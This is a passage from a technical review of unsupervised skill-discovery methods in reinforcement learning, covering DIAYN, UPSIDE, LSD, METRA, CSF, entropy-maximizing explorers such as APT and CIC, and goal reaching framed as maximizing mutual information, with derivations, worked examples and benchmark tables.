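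Lintunen, Ady and Guckelsberger (2024), in *Diversity Progress for Goal Selection in Discriminability-Motivated RL*, address the wasted practice by measuring how much practising each skill has recently improved the discriminator's accuracy on all skills, then selecting the most productive skills more often. In three environments with 20 skills, the prior did not collapse. After 100 rounds of training on the half-cheetah, the skills were easier to tell apart than DIAYN's. This evidence is fairly weak, because it comes from inspecting a plot by eye, and DIAYN's skills also became distinguishable eventually.

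Achiam and colleagues start with a few skills and add more once the discriminator can recognize the existing ones. This made training more stable and let a single agent learn many more behaviours than it did with a fixed number of skills. *One After Another* (2022) applied a similar schedule to DIAYN and found that it improved DIAYN on the ant but may have produced more degenerate skills than giving each skill its own network. When the environment changed during training, the schedule also left many "dead" skills, which slowed the addition of new ones.

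These methods change how often the agent practises each skill, but they don't raise the reward for unfamiliar states or make distant states more valuable than nearby ones.

### UPSIDE

*Direct then Diffuse* introduces UPSIDE, which changes both the discriminator's input and the number of skills. Each skill first travels in a consistent direction for a fixed number of steps and then moves randomly. The discriminator receives only states from the random part. If the directed parts of two skills ended a centimetre apart, their random parts would overlap, so the agent has to move the skills further apart for the discriminator to distinguish them. The random steps act like the noise in the earlier example, except that the designer chooses how many there are.

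UPSIDE trains a small group of skills and checks how much probability the discriminator assigns to the correct one. If the average is above 0.8 for every skill, it adds another skill. If some skills fall short, it removes the least recognizable one and retrains the rest. It then starts new groups where the successful skills end, so the skills form a growing tree. The agent can follow existing skills to the edge of the familiar area and only has to learn the next short stretch.

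The paper proves that, for some threshold, finding the largest number of skills that pass this test maximizes a lower bound on the mutual information. That threshold is hard to calculate, so the experiments used 0.8 throughout.

The table shows how many of 100 equal squares the learned skills reached in two 50×50 mazes, after at most ten million steps of training.

| Method | Maze with narrow passages | U-shaped maze |
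|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 29.2 | 23.3 |
| DIAYN, 50 skills | 30.0 | 25.3 |
| DIAYN, number of skills adjusted during training | 18.0 | 15.7 |
| DIAYN, skills arranged in a tree | 38.3 | 49.7 |
| EDL, 50 skills, with evenly spread states supplied | 33.3 | 52.3 |
| UPSIDE without the tree, 50 skills | 51.3 | 57.3 |
| UPSIDE | 85.7 | 71.3 |

DIAYN with 50 skills did barely better than random actions, and adjusting the number of skills during training made its coverage worse. Comparisons between versions of UPSIDE and DIAYN suggest that the tree and the random steps both help and work best together. EDL received evenly spread states and still covered only a third of the maze with narrow passages, so knowing which states exist doesn't ensure that a policy can learn to reach them.

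UPSIDE reduces both main problems, but it gives no additional reward for moving two skills further apart once their random parts no longer overlap. It also needs to reset the agent to its starting point and relies on a suitable description of the state. In the robot experiments, the discriminator received only x-y position for the ant and horizontal position for the half-cheetah. DIAYN's half-cheetah learned to fall on its back, while UPSIDE's learned to move forwards and backwards on its back.

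## Adding a measure of distance between states

Once skills are distinguishable, mutual information gives no further reward for moving them apart. The most common fix is to make the objective depend on the distance between the skills' states. Methods that do this differ mainly in how they measure that distance.

### From bits to distance

The 1-Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn the first into the second. If each distribution puts all its probability on a single point, and the two points differ, the Wasserstein distance is the distance between the points. The KL divergence is infinite whether the points are a centimetre or a kilometre apart.

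Mutual information is the KL divergence between p(s,z), the distribution of states and codes that occur together, and p(s)p(z), the distribution that would result if the state had nothing to do with the code. The Wasserstein dependency measure, which Ozair and colleagues proposed in 2019, keeps the same comparison but uses the Wasserstein distance W:

I_W(S;Z) = W(p(s,z), p(s)p(z)).

Suppose two equally likely skills, coded +1 and −1, always end x metres to the right and left of the start, respectively. The mutual information is 1 bit for any x above zero. A simple distance-aware score is the average product of the final position and the code, which equals x. Moving the endpoints from 1 cm to 10 metres from the start raises the score from 0.01 to 10 but leaves the mutual information at 1 bit.

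The full dependency measure may grow less than this, because it compares pairs of states and codes, so probability can also be moved by changing the code instead of the state. If the two codes count as 2 metres apart, the measure equals x until x reaches 1 metre, then stays at 1. In the METRA paper, Park and colleagues maximize a simplified score without this ceiling. A footnote relates this score to a distance that gives differences between codes more weight as the states spread out. With that distance, the full measure in the example also equals x.

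### Deriving the common reward

A function f is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than the distance between its inputs, so that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ d(x,y). By a theorem called Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, the Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their averages of f that any 1-Lipschitz function can achieve. For the dependency measure, this gives

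I_W(S;Z) = max over f of {E[f(s,z)] for pairs that occur together − E[f(s,z)] for random pairs}.

Here f scores how well a state and a code match. Without the constraint, multiplying f by a large number would increase the difference even if behaviour stayed the same. The constraint lets f give very different scores to two states only if they are far apart.

The training program could learn f and use it as a reward, but it would have to compare every state with many random codes. Park and colleagues derive a cheaper reward in four steps:

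1. Write the score as φ(s)·ψ(z), the inner product of two learned vectors, and make φ and ψ each 1-Lipschitz. With enough dimensions, such a product can represent any score, although the two separate constraints are not exactly equivalent to the one on f.
2. Consider only the final state s_T, as variational intrinsic control does.
3. Write φ(s_T) as φ(s₀) plus the sum of the changes in φ at each step. This is a telescoping sum, in which all the intermediate values cancel. The starting state doesn't depend on the code, so φ(s₀) drops out of the difference.
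4. Set ψ(z) = z and choose a prior whose codes average to zero. The term for random pairs then vanishes.

What remains is a reward that the agent can receive at every step:

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z.

The code is now a direction in the space of φ, and the agent earns reward by moving in that direction. Suppose φ(s) is the agent's position on a line, in metres. An agent with code +1 that walks 10 metres to the right in one-metre steps earns 1 per step, and it loses all 10 if it walks back to the start.

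The codes must average to zero because otherwise all the skills could do the same thing. With codes (1,0) and (0,1), two skills could both go to the same distant place and still earn a positive reward on average. With codes (1,−1) and (−1,1), their rewards for going to the same place would sum to zero.

Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery (LSD) had already arrived at this reward in 2022 by another route. Park and colleagues started from the information bound for continuous codes, with a discriminator that predicts the code as the displacement Δ = φ(s_T) − φ(s₀). The bound is then the average of

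−½‖z − Δ‖² = Δ·z − ½‖Δ‖² − ½‖z‖²,

plus a constant. The last term does not depend on behaviour. The first rewards movement in the direction of the code, and the second penalizes long displacements. LSD drops the penalty and requires φ to be 1-Lipschitz, so the agent can only lengthen Δ by changing its actual state more. The method therefore began as an information bound with one term removed.

### Three ways to measure distance

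LSD uses Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between the lists of numbers that describe two states. In the 2022 experiments, its skills took a simulated ant far from the start in almost every direction. They covered more ground than those of six earlier methods, including versions in which the designers had restricted the discriminator to x-y position. With 16 discrete codes, the ant learned five ways of travelling, six of rotating, two flips and three static poses.

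Euclidean distance depends on how the state is represented. Measuring a joint angle in degrees instead of radians makes it count 57 times as much. For camera images, the pixel distance between two images may have little to do with how far the robot has moved. Rewarding Euclidean distance also doesn't specifically encourage a robot arm to touch a nearby object, because the arm can change the state just as much by waving.

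Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (CSD), instead measure how unusual a transition is for the agent's current skills. The program learns to predict the mean μ(s) and covariance Σ(s) of the next state, and sets

d(s,s′) = (s′ − μ(s))ᵀ Σ(s)⁻¹ (s′ − μ(s)).

For a single variable, this distance is the squared number of standard deviations between the next state and the prediction. Suppose the arm's position typically varies by 10 cm in one step and an object's by 1 mm. Moving the arm 10 cm from its predicted position is then a distance of 1, while moving the object 1 cm is a distance of 100. As the agent learns to move the object, the object's typical variation grows and the same movement counts as a smaller distance, so the agent can gain more by learning something harder.

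This quantity can differ between the two directions, and a detour can be shorter than the direct route, so it is not a true distance. CSD shows that this doesn't matter for the constraint, because requiring ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ d(x,y) for any non-negative function d is equivalent to requiring it for some distance that is symmetric, satisfies the triangle inequality, and is never larger than d.

In a simulated kitchen with 13 possible tasks, such as opening a microwave, CSD's 16 skills achieved 10 tasks on average. DIAYN's achieved 4, LSD's 2 and DADS's none. In three environments with a robot arm and one object, CSD was the only method that learned to move the object in all three. It did about as well as the best earlier method did when Park and colleagues configured that method to consider only the object's position. The learned distance could therefore largely replace a designer's choice of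 which part of the state matters.

METRA measures distance as the smallest number of steps needed to get from one state to another. This number, and therefore the objective, is the same whether the agent receives its state as coordinates or as an image. The program doesn't need to calculate the number, because keeping ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ at or below 1 for states one step apart ensures that a route of 50 steps changes φ by at most 50.

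The vector φ has few dimensions (two for the ant), so it can't represent every difference between states. Training favours the differences that take the most steps to cross. For the ant, this is location, since it can change its leg pose much faster than it can cross a large floor. Park and colleagues compare this to principal component analysis, which summarizes data by the directions in which it varies most. They prove that a simplified linear version of METRA is equivalent to principal component analysis.

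### METRA's tests and limits

METRA outperformed DIAYN and DADS in a comparison with 11 earlier methods, four of which were for skill discovery. The comparison used five environments. The ant and the half-cheetah received their positions and joint angles as numbers, while the four-legged robot, the humanoid and a kitchen robot arm received only 64×64 colour images. None of the other methods learned to move around from images as well as METRA did.

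Six of the other methods were designed wholly or partly for exploration, and reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar or unpredictable states. For these methods, Park and colleagues counted every place visited at any point in training, which favors methods that keep moving to new places. METRA still had the best coverage in most environments. The exploration methods did reasonably well in the kitchen but left much of the ant's surroundings unexplored, because an ant can keep finding new combinations of joint angles without going anywhere.

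The last comparison was with LEXA, which explores and trains a separate policy to reach goals. To reach a goal g from state s, METRA uses the code that points from φ(s) to φ(g), so it doesn't need a separate policy. It did best on all five goal-reaching tasks without additional training.

These tests suit METRA in some respects. The coverage score for the walking robots counted the places they reached, which favours a method built to make them travel far. Distance travelled is also most likely to indicate useful variety when robots walk in an open space. The image-based robots walked on coloured floors that revealed their location, but the other image-based methods had the same floors, so this doesn't explain METRA's lead. The kitchen results are better evidence that the method works more widely.

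**One-way travel.** Suppose an agent can go down a slide in one step but needs 50 steps to climb back up. Because the slide takes one step, the distance between φ(top) and φ(bottom) can't exceed 1, and that distance is the same in both directions. With codes of length 1, the agent earns a total reward of at most 1 for the climb, the same maximum as for the slide. In the four-door world, METRA would treat the locked room D as one step from the hall, like the other rooms, although the agent can never return from it.

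Park and colleagues suggest replacing the Euclidean distance between φ vectors with a quasimetric, a distance that can depend on direction. *Learning The Minimum Action Distance* (2025) describes several ways to build one with neural networks. But earlier quasimetric methods fail in random environments or when they learn from data collected by a poor policy, according to *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (2025), which proposes a remedy for goal-reaching agents.

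With ψ(z) = z, the agent earns the most reward for each skill by moving in a straight line through the space of φ. Its actual path can still curve, but Park and colleagues acknowledge that favouring straight lines in this space may restrict the variety of behaviours. METRA also assumes that the environment's dynamics stay fixed and that the agent observes the full state.

### Can mutual information explain the gains?

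Zheng and colleagues argue that METRA's success doesn't require the Wasserstein distance. They separate how METRA learns φ from how it trains the policy.

For φ, they start from a contrastive lower bound on the information that a transition carries about the skill:

I(S,S′;Z) ≥ E[(φ(s′) − φ(s))·z] − E[log E′ exp((φ(s′) − φ(s))·z′)],

where z′ is a random code and E′ averages over such codes. The first term is METRA's objective. The second discourages φ from changing in ways that would also match random codes. If the codes are spread evenly over all directions in d dimensions and the change in φ is small, the logarithm is approximately ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖²/2d. It therefore acts as a penalty on the length of each step, much like METRA's constraint. In two dimensions, for a step of length 1, the approximation gives 0.25 and the exact value is 0.236.

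The match depends on Zheng and colleagues' claim that METRA constrains only the average squared length of a step. Two steps with squared lengths of 0.5 and 1.5 would satisfy that constraint, because they average 1. In METRA's published loss, however, a step below the limit can offset at most a small amount ε of another step's excess, so the first step can't make up for the second. Zheng and colleagues ignore ε because it is only 0.001. But a smaller ε makes the loss closer to a constraint on every step, so this part of their derivation is weak.

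Their experiments are more convincing. After they trained METRA on the ant, the squared length averaged 0.988 but varied between steps, which suggests that METRA doesn't strictly enforce its constraint in practice. When they replaced METRA's loss for φ with the contrastive bound, the ant covered as much ground as before.

The policy's reward in METRA, however, contains only the first term of the bound. Zheng and colleagues call the missing second term an anti-exploration term. To see why, suppose there are two codes, +1 and −1, and a step changes φ by r in the direction of the code.

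| Change in φ | Reward with both terms, nats | Reward with the first term only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 3 |

With both terms, the reward approaches ln 2, or 1 bit, the most information that two skills can carry. Dropping the second term from the reward removes this limit. The program still uses the term when it trains φ, which stops φ from growing indefinitely.

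Zheng and colleagues also interpret the shortened reward as a lower bound on an information bottleneck, which is the information that transitions carry about the skill minus the information they carry about the change in φ. The bound can't hold for every φ, because multiplying φ by 1,000 multiplies the reward by 1,000 but leaves both amounts of information unchanged.

Their own method, Contrastive Successor Features (CSF), learns φ from the contrastive bound and trains the policy with METRA's reward. It also predicts a vector of successor features, which is the total future change in φ. The inner product of this vector with a code gives the expected return for that code. They tested CSF in METRA's five environments and a sixth with a robot arm. They measured coverage, goal reaching without further training, and control by a second policy that chooses among the skills. CSF and METRA performed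 about equally well overall, though each did better on some tasks.

CSF failed to discover skills on the ant when Zheng and colleagues restored the anti-exploration term to the policy's reward. It also failed when they replaced (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z with other ways of scoring a transition, such as a single network that takes both states as input.

Both sides' results therefore indicate that maximizing mutual information alone was not enough. CSF uses an information bound to learn φ, but its policy doesn't maximize that bound. This fits with Levy and colleagues' finding that CSF's skills carried little measurable information about the final observation.

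CSF matched METRA's gains with a contrastive loss, so the Wasserstein distance isn't needed to explain them. But CSF keeps much of METRA's distance-based method, since it limits how much the representation φ changes at each step and rewards the agent for the total change in one direction. LSD did something similar in 2022 by taking an information bound and dropping its penalty on long displacements. This reward therefore seems to matter more than the choice between Wasserstein distance and mutual information, although Zheng and colleagues tested the individual parts of CSF only on the ant.

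The Wasserstein account can still be useful in proofs. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* uses it to prove a result about environments that look the same after a rotation. If the dynamics, starting states, skill prior and distance all share this symmetry, then so does at least one optimal set of skills, meaning that rotating both the state and the skill code rotates the action. The paper's method searches only for such skills, and it reaches more states than a strong distance-based method that ignores symmetry.

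### Speed and repeated movements

Atanassov, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Skill Discovery*, found that because LSD and METRA reward distance, they produced fast, aggressive motions that would be unsuitable for most real robots. They restored the penalty that LSD had dropped but kept the Lipschitz constraint. Each skill now has to match its code's length as well as its direction, so a short code can produce slow walking. With this method and extra rewards for smooth movement, a real four-legged robot reached chosen positions without training on that task.

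This doesn't contradict the failure of CSF with the anti-exploration term. Atanassov and colleagues drew codes with lengths of up to 50 and required displacements in φ to be no longer than those in the state space, so the robot has to move at least 50 units in the state space to match a code of length 50. In CSF every code has length 1, and no comparable requirement forces the agent to travel. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) combines METRA's original reward with a reward for matching the code's length, and uses the mixture to control how fast a skill runs.

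The telescoping sum causes a different problem with repeated movements. If the agent returns to its starting state, the changes in φ add up to zero, so the total reward is zero. A walking robot avoids this if its state includes its location, but if the state contains only its posture, one full stride returns it to its starting state.

*Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* ran into this problem when it tried to combine METRA with recordings of human movement. Adding the time or the robot's location to the state didn't help, because φ then mainly represented the added variable. The paper went back to DIAYN, whose reward depends on the state the agent reaches rather than on the change between states.

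Park, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Periodic Skill Discovery*, instead arrange the states in a circle. The code is a number L, and the program learns to place states that are L steps apart at opposite points on a circle of diameter L. The reward is highest when each step moves the agent 1/(2L) of the way round, so the movement should repeat every 2L steps, or every 20 steps when L = 10. The resulting skills helped the robots clear hurdles, and combining this method with METRA produced more varied behaviour than either did alone.

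### Starting from a different place

Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, compared METRA and CSF again and introduced a new method, GenDa. A second policy chose among the frozen skills to reach random goals. The robot started either where it had started during practice or in a random place. The table gives the share of goals reached, averaged over four runs.

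| Robot and input | Start | CSF | METRA | GenDa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, numbers | Same | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Humanoid, numbers | Random | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| Quadruped, numbers | Same | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Quadruped, numbers | Random | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Dog, numbers | Same | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Dog, numbers | Random | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Humanoid, images | Same | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
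| Humanoid, images | Random | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Quadruped, images | Same | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Quadruped, images | Random | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

METRA did better than CSF on the four-legged robot. On the humanoid, the results were mixed, and CSF's varied widely between runs. Both methods did much worse from random starting places, and both failed on the dog, which has many more joints to control.

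GenDa keeps METRA's objective and changes two other things. The first is how old data is labelled. The program stores each trajectory with the code that produced it and reuses it later, but by then φ has changed, so the code may no longer match the direction of movement. GenDa relabels the trajectory with the direction from φ(s₀) to φ(s_T) under the current φ. It also adds a term to keep these directions spread out, because φ could otherwise satisfy the objective by making them all alike.

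METRA's policy observes the agent's absolute position and can come to depend on it, so the same code may produce a different path from a new starting place. GenDa's second change is to hide from the policy the information that φ already contains, which is mostly about location. Without this change, coverage during practice stayed high, but the robot had difficulty reaching goals from random starting places. High coverage from one starting place is therefore weak evidence that an agent can use its skills elsewhere.

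GenDa inherits METRA's bias toward large movements, which Park and colleagues say makes it harder to learn the small, precise movements needed to handle objects.

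## Maximizing the entropy of visited states

Rewarding distance is one way to make an agent travel. Another is to reward it for spreading its visits over as many states as possible, which means maximizing the state entropy H(S). Rearranging the forward form shows how this relates to skill information:

H(S) = I(S;Z) + H(S|Z).

State entropy measures how spread out the visited states are. Skill information measures only the part of that spread determined by the choice of skill. The rest, H(S|Z), is variation within each skill, which can come from the agent's random actions or from the environment.

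The table shows the difference in the four-door world, where S is the room after one step. In the last two rows, S also includes a lamp that is on or off at random, whatever the agent does.

| Behaviour | H(S), bits | I(S;Z), bits | H(S\|Z), bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every skill picks a door at random | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Each of four skills takes its own door | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Random doors, with the lamp | 3 | 0 | 3 |
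| Own doors, with the lamp | 3 | 2 | 1 |

An agent that picks doors at random maximizes state entropy without learning any skills. The lamp adds one bit of entropy under every behaviour, so it doesn't change which behaviour maximizes entropy.

Randomness that occurs only in some places changes which behavior maximizes state entropy. Suppose there is no lamp, but room A has a screen that shows one of 16 pictures at random. State entropy is then highest, at 4.25 bits, when the agent goes to room A 84% of the time. Even if each door has its own skill, the skill information at those visit frequencies is only 0.88 bits. It reaches its maximum of 2 bits when the agent visits all four rooms equally often.

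### When the two objectives agree

The objectives agree when H(S|Z) is the same for every behaviour the agent could choose. In a deterministic world where S is the final state and there is a skill for every reachable state, both objectives also reach their maximum when each skill leads to a different state and the agent uses all the skills equally often.

When every visited state counts, maximizing state entropy can conflict with maximizing skill information, even without any randomness. With γ = 0.9, the four skills that each walk into a room and stay there have 1.8 bits of skill information, the most possible, and 2.27 bits of state entropy. An agent that maximizes entropy would sometimes return to the hall, until all five states were equally likely and the entropy was 2.32 bits. This lowers the skill information, because every skill passes through the hall.

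Neither objective measures how much the agent learns about its environment. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) presents small environments in which one opening action reveals an unknown fact about how the environment works. In one, every policy that maximizes state entropy instead moves to a random state that reveals nothing, and stays there. In another, every optimal set of DIAYN skills takes the revealing action at most half the time. In a third, agents that seek empowerment never take it, because it would switch off a display that responds to their buttons. These are exact results about optimal policies, so better training would not change them, but they don't show how often such situations arise in practice.

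### Why a mixture of policies helps

A program could try to maximize entropy by giving each state s a reward of −log ρ(s), which is higher for rarely visited states. But the reward then depends on the policy being trained. If the agent learns to go to room A, visits to room A become common and its reward falls, so the next policy goes to room B, and so on. Each policy is the best response to the latest rewards but visits only one room.

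Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, solve this by keeping all the policies. Each round has four steps:

1. Estimate how often the current mixture of policies visits each state.
2. Give each state a reward equal to the rate at which entropy would grow if the mixture visited it slightly more. Rare states get the most.
3. Find a policy that is nearly the best for this reward.
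4. Add it to the mixture with a small weight and scale down the other weights.

The agent draws one policy from the mixture at the start of each episode and follows it throughout. Hazan and colleagues prove that the mixture comes within ε of the maximum entropy after a number of rounds that grows roughly as the number of states divided by ε². The proof assumes that the program carries out steps 1 and 3 accurately, which is the difficult part in a large environment.

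The method works because the state distribution of a mixture of policies is the average of their state distributions, and the entropy of an average is never less than the average of the entropies. Averaging the policies' action probabilities can give a lower entropy. Suppose a left turn leads to a choice between rooms 1 and 2, and a right turn to a choice between rooms 2 and 3. One policy turns left two thirds of the time and then picks evenly between rooms 1 and 2. After a right turn, it always enters room 3. This policy reaches each room a third of the time, and so does its mirror image. A policy that averages their action probabilities reaches rooms 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8. Drawing one of the two policies at random for each episode keeps all three probabilities at 1/3.

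A mixture of policies is easier to learn, but a single policy can also reach the maximum entropy. For any mixture, a single policy that picks each action as often as the mixture does in each state has the same state occupancy. For example, merging four skills that each take a different door gives one policy that picks a door uniformly at random. The entropy of the room after one step is still 2 bits, but the skill information falls from 2 bits to 0. The entropy objective therefore doesn't reward keeping the skills separate.

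### State Marginal Matching

*Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching* (Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2019) generalizes the objective by letting the designer choose a target distribution p\*(s). Training minimizes the KL divergence from the policy's state distribution ρ(s) to the target, which amounts to a reward of log p\*(s) − log ρ(s). A uniform target gives ordinary entropy maximization, and a designer can steer the agent away from dangerous states by giving them a low target probability. The method trains a policy and a density model against each other, and each responds to the average of the other's past versions. This averaging serves the same purpose as Hazan and colleagues' mixture.

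A second version trains several policies, indexed by a code z, with the reward

log p\*(s) − log ρ(s|z) + log p(z|s) − log p(z).

If the target is uniform, the first term is a constant. The second averages to H(S|Z), and the last two together average to I(S;Z), so the reward corresponds term by term to the identity at the start of this section. Lee and colleagues conclude that skill-discovery methods almost perform distribution matching but omit the second term, which may explain why they had failed to scale to complex tasks.

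The drawback of restoring that term is that it rewards each skill for visiting many different states. Four skills that each pick a door at random score as well as four that each take a different door.

### Measuring entropy by distance

Estimating ρ(s) is hard when states are images. Liu and Abbeel (2021), in *Behavior From the Void*, avoid it with a method called APT, which uses the fact that points lie far apart where their density is low. A network turns each state into a short vector h with n numbers. The program finds its k nearest neighbours h_j in a batch of past states and gives the reward

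r = log(1 + average of ‖h − h_j‖ⁿ).

If each vector has two numbers, a state whose neighbours are all 0.1 away earns a reward of 0.01, and one whose neighbours are all 3 away earns 2.3. The follow-up paper, *APS* (2021), notes that the underlying estimator converges to the true entropy as the number of samples grows.

Unlike mutual information, this reward depends on distance, so stretching the representation raises it. The choice of representation therefore determines which differences between states matter, much as the choice of distance does in METRA and related methods. APT trains its network to place slightly altered copies of one image close together and different images far apart.

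Liu and Abbeel tested APT by letting an agent practise without a reward and then giving it a task. On 26 Atari games, APT improved by 54% on the algorithm it was built on, and it reached human level on 12 of the full set of 57 games. On simulated robots, an agent that practised with a bonus for rarely visited states did no better than one trained from scratch. Liu and Abbeel attribute this to the difficulty of modelling density in images.

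APT compares states with a store of experience from all earlier policies, so it measures the entropy of that store. This is a flaw if the goal is one policy that explores well. The store resembles Hazan and colleagues' mixture, but APT keeps only the latest policy when training ends. Lee, Sun and Abbeel (2025), in *SEMDICE*, tested a reward of this kind in 100 random environments with 20 states each. It spread the stored experience almost perfectly, but the policy itself did not reach the maximum entropy. Their own method, which uses the stored data to solve directly for the best state occupancy, did reach the maximum.

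### Adding entropy to skill learning

Contrastive Intrinsic Control (CIC; Laskin, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combines APT's reward with skill codes. A contrastive loss trains two networks so that the vector for a transition resembles the vector for the code that produced it. The policy receives the code as input, and its reward is a nearest-neighbour estimate of the entropy of the transition vectors.

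Laskin and colleagues derive CIC from the forward form, H(S) − H(S|Z), but the policy's reward includes only the first term, H(S). For a given representation, a policy that ignored its skill code would earn the same reward if it visited the same transitions. In tests on two robots, entropy alone gave an average score of 0.78, compared with 0.62 with the discriminator's score added to the reward and 0.77 with a bonus for the discriminator's uncertainty. Training still collapsed without the contrastive loss, which uses skill information to shape the representation.

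The main test was URLB, which has 12 tasks for a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm. Each agent practised for two million steps without a reward and then trained on a task for 100,000. CIC's average score over the middle half of the runs was 79% higher than the next-best skill-discovery method's and 18% higher than the best exploration method's.

Laskin and colleagues also found one reason older skill methods did badly on URLB. DIAYN had been tested on a version of the hopper in which the episode ends when the robot falls. In that version, an agent that received a reward of 1 at every step beat DIAYN on the hopping task. In a version with episodes of fixed length, both scored almost nothing. Some of DIAYN's early success therefore came from the rule for ending episodes.

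*Balancing State Exploration and Skill Diversity in Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that CIC's skills are energetic but too similar. Adding a reward for distinguishable skills made them more diverse, but when that reward was weighted heavily, the robots went back to holding static poses. The paper's method, ComSD, sets the weight according to the first number in the skill code, so some skills are trained mainly to explore and others mainly to be distinguishable.

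Liu and colleagues tested the skills in two ways on 16 tasks. When a meta-controller had to choose among frozen skills, ComSD beat all six earlier methods on 15 tasks. CIC started with higher scores than ComSD but barely improved, as one would expect if its skills are similar. When the program picked one skill and continued training it, as URLB does, ComSD matched or beat CIC on only 11 tasks. Liu and colleagues point out that this second test is a poor measure of diversity because it uses a single skill. CIC's lead on URLB is therefore good evidence that entropy gives a useful starting point for training, but weak evidence that CIC learns a useful set of skills.

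No method in Liu and colleagues' comparison was best at everything. CeSD, which gives each skill its own cluster of states to explore, beat CIC and ComSD on all four tasks for the four-legged robot when the program continued training one skill. On the walking task, it scored 889, against 735 for ComSD and 621 for CIC. But ComSD matched or beat CeSD on 11 of the 16 tasks in that test. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* reports leading results on URLB with its method, SD3. SD3's main reward measures how far a skill's states deviate from those of other skills, and the average of this reward exceeds I(S;Z) by at most log λ, where λ is a weight the designer sets. Another reward encourages each skill to visit states that are new to it, which tends to raise H(S|Z). SD3 thus encourages both parts of state entropy, as the mixture version of State Marginal Matching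 does.

Methods that maximize entropy without learning skills have improved less. SEMDICE scored highest among them on URLB in its own paper's tests, but still below CIC, and METRA covered more states than pure exploration methods in most of the environments it was tested in. *Exploratory Diffusion Policy for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Ying, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the nearest-neighbour estimate with a diffusion model of the agent's past experience, and rewards the agent for visiting states that are rare in that experience. CIC's two components remain in use, including in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*.

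### Is it all constrained entropy?

*Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* argues that empowerment, active inference and maximum-occupancy agents all maximize entropy under some constraint. Active inference is a theory in which agents choose actions that lead to preferred observations and reduce their uncertainty. An agent that maximizes empowerment makes its observations as varied as possible while keeping them under its control.

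This description is accurate, since it puts the forward form into words: H(S) is the variety and H(S|Z) is the part outside the agent's control. The paper doesn't discuss skill learning, but the description extends to it easily. One can write a whole family of objectives as

H(S) − β H(S|Z),

where β sets how strictly the agent must control the outcome. State entropy has β = 0 and skill information has β = 1.

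The common description doesn't determine how an agent behaves in the example with the random screen. If each door has its own skill, the best share of visits to room A is 84% for β = 0, 57% for β = ½, 25% for β = 1 and 2% for β = 2. All four agents maximize entropy, and the last three do so under a penalty for lack of control, yet the agent with β = ½ spends most of its time at the screen and the agent with β = 2 almost never goes there. The behaviour depends on the strength of the constraint, which the general principle doesn't specify. The account is therefore a redescription of empowerment and skill learning, though it is still useful for comparing objectives by how each one defines control.

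The paper also tries to derive a closer link between empowerment and active inference, but the derivation starts from an incorrect formula. It writes the information between policies and observations as the entropy of the policies minus the entropy of the observations given the policy, taking the first term from the reverse form and the second from the forward form. If four equally likely policies all go through door A, this formula gives 2 − 0 = 2 bits, but the true value is 0. The mistake doesn't affect an earlier result, cited in the paper, that empowerment is a special case of active inference when the expected outcomes of all policies are equally far from the preferred ones.

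## Reaching goals as maximizing mutual information

If an agent's skills are numbered codes, a user can't tell it where to go without knowing what each code does. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning avoids this problem by using target states as the codes. The policy becomes π(a|s,g), and the agent earns a reward for reaching the goal state g, often the negative of its distance from g. This approach dates back at least to Kaelbling's 1993 work, long before DIAYN, but its usual reward is a special case of the reward in skill discovery.

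### From a discriminator to a distance

The derivation starts from the skill-learning reward, log q(z|s) − log p(z), and takes three steps:

1. Let the code be the goal, so that z = g, and draw goals from a fixed distribution p(g).
2. Instead of training the discriminator, fix it as a Gaussian centred on the state s that the agent reached, with the same width σ in each of the n dimensions.
3. Take its logarithm: log q(g|s) = −‖g − s‖²/(2σ²) − (n/2) log(2πσ²).

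The last term is a constant, and the agent's behaviour can't change log p(g). This leaves the negative squared distance to the goal, multiplied by a constant. In *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Sharma and colleagues (2021) conclude that ordinary goal reaching maximizes a lower bound on I(S;G), although usually a very loose one.

Suppose the program draws goals evenly from a 10-metre line, and the agent's final position has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The final position then provides 1.54 bits of information about the goal. The bound is 1.27 bits if σ is 1 metre and −67 bits if σ is 10 centimetres. The same policy is best in both cases, even though the second bound is much looser, because σ only rescales the reward.

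### Between goals and skills

Choi and colleagues arrange methods on a scale according to how much the discriminator can learn.

| Method | Centre of the Gaussian | What training can adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Standard goal reaching | The reached state, s | Nothing |
| Adaptive-variance goal reaching | The reached state, s | The width in each dimension |
| Linear goal reaching | As, where A is a matrix | How the numbers in the state combine |
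| DIAYN with continuous codes | μ(s), a neural network | Almost any feature of the state |

A fixed discriminator gives a stable reward, and a user knows what each goal means. A flexible discriminator can tighten the bound on mutual information, but the reward then changes during training and a code no longer corresponds to a specific state.

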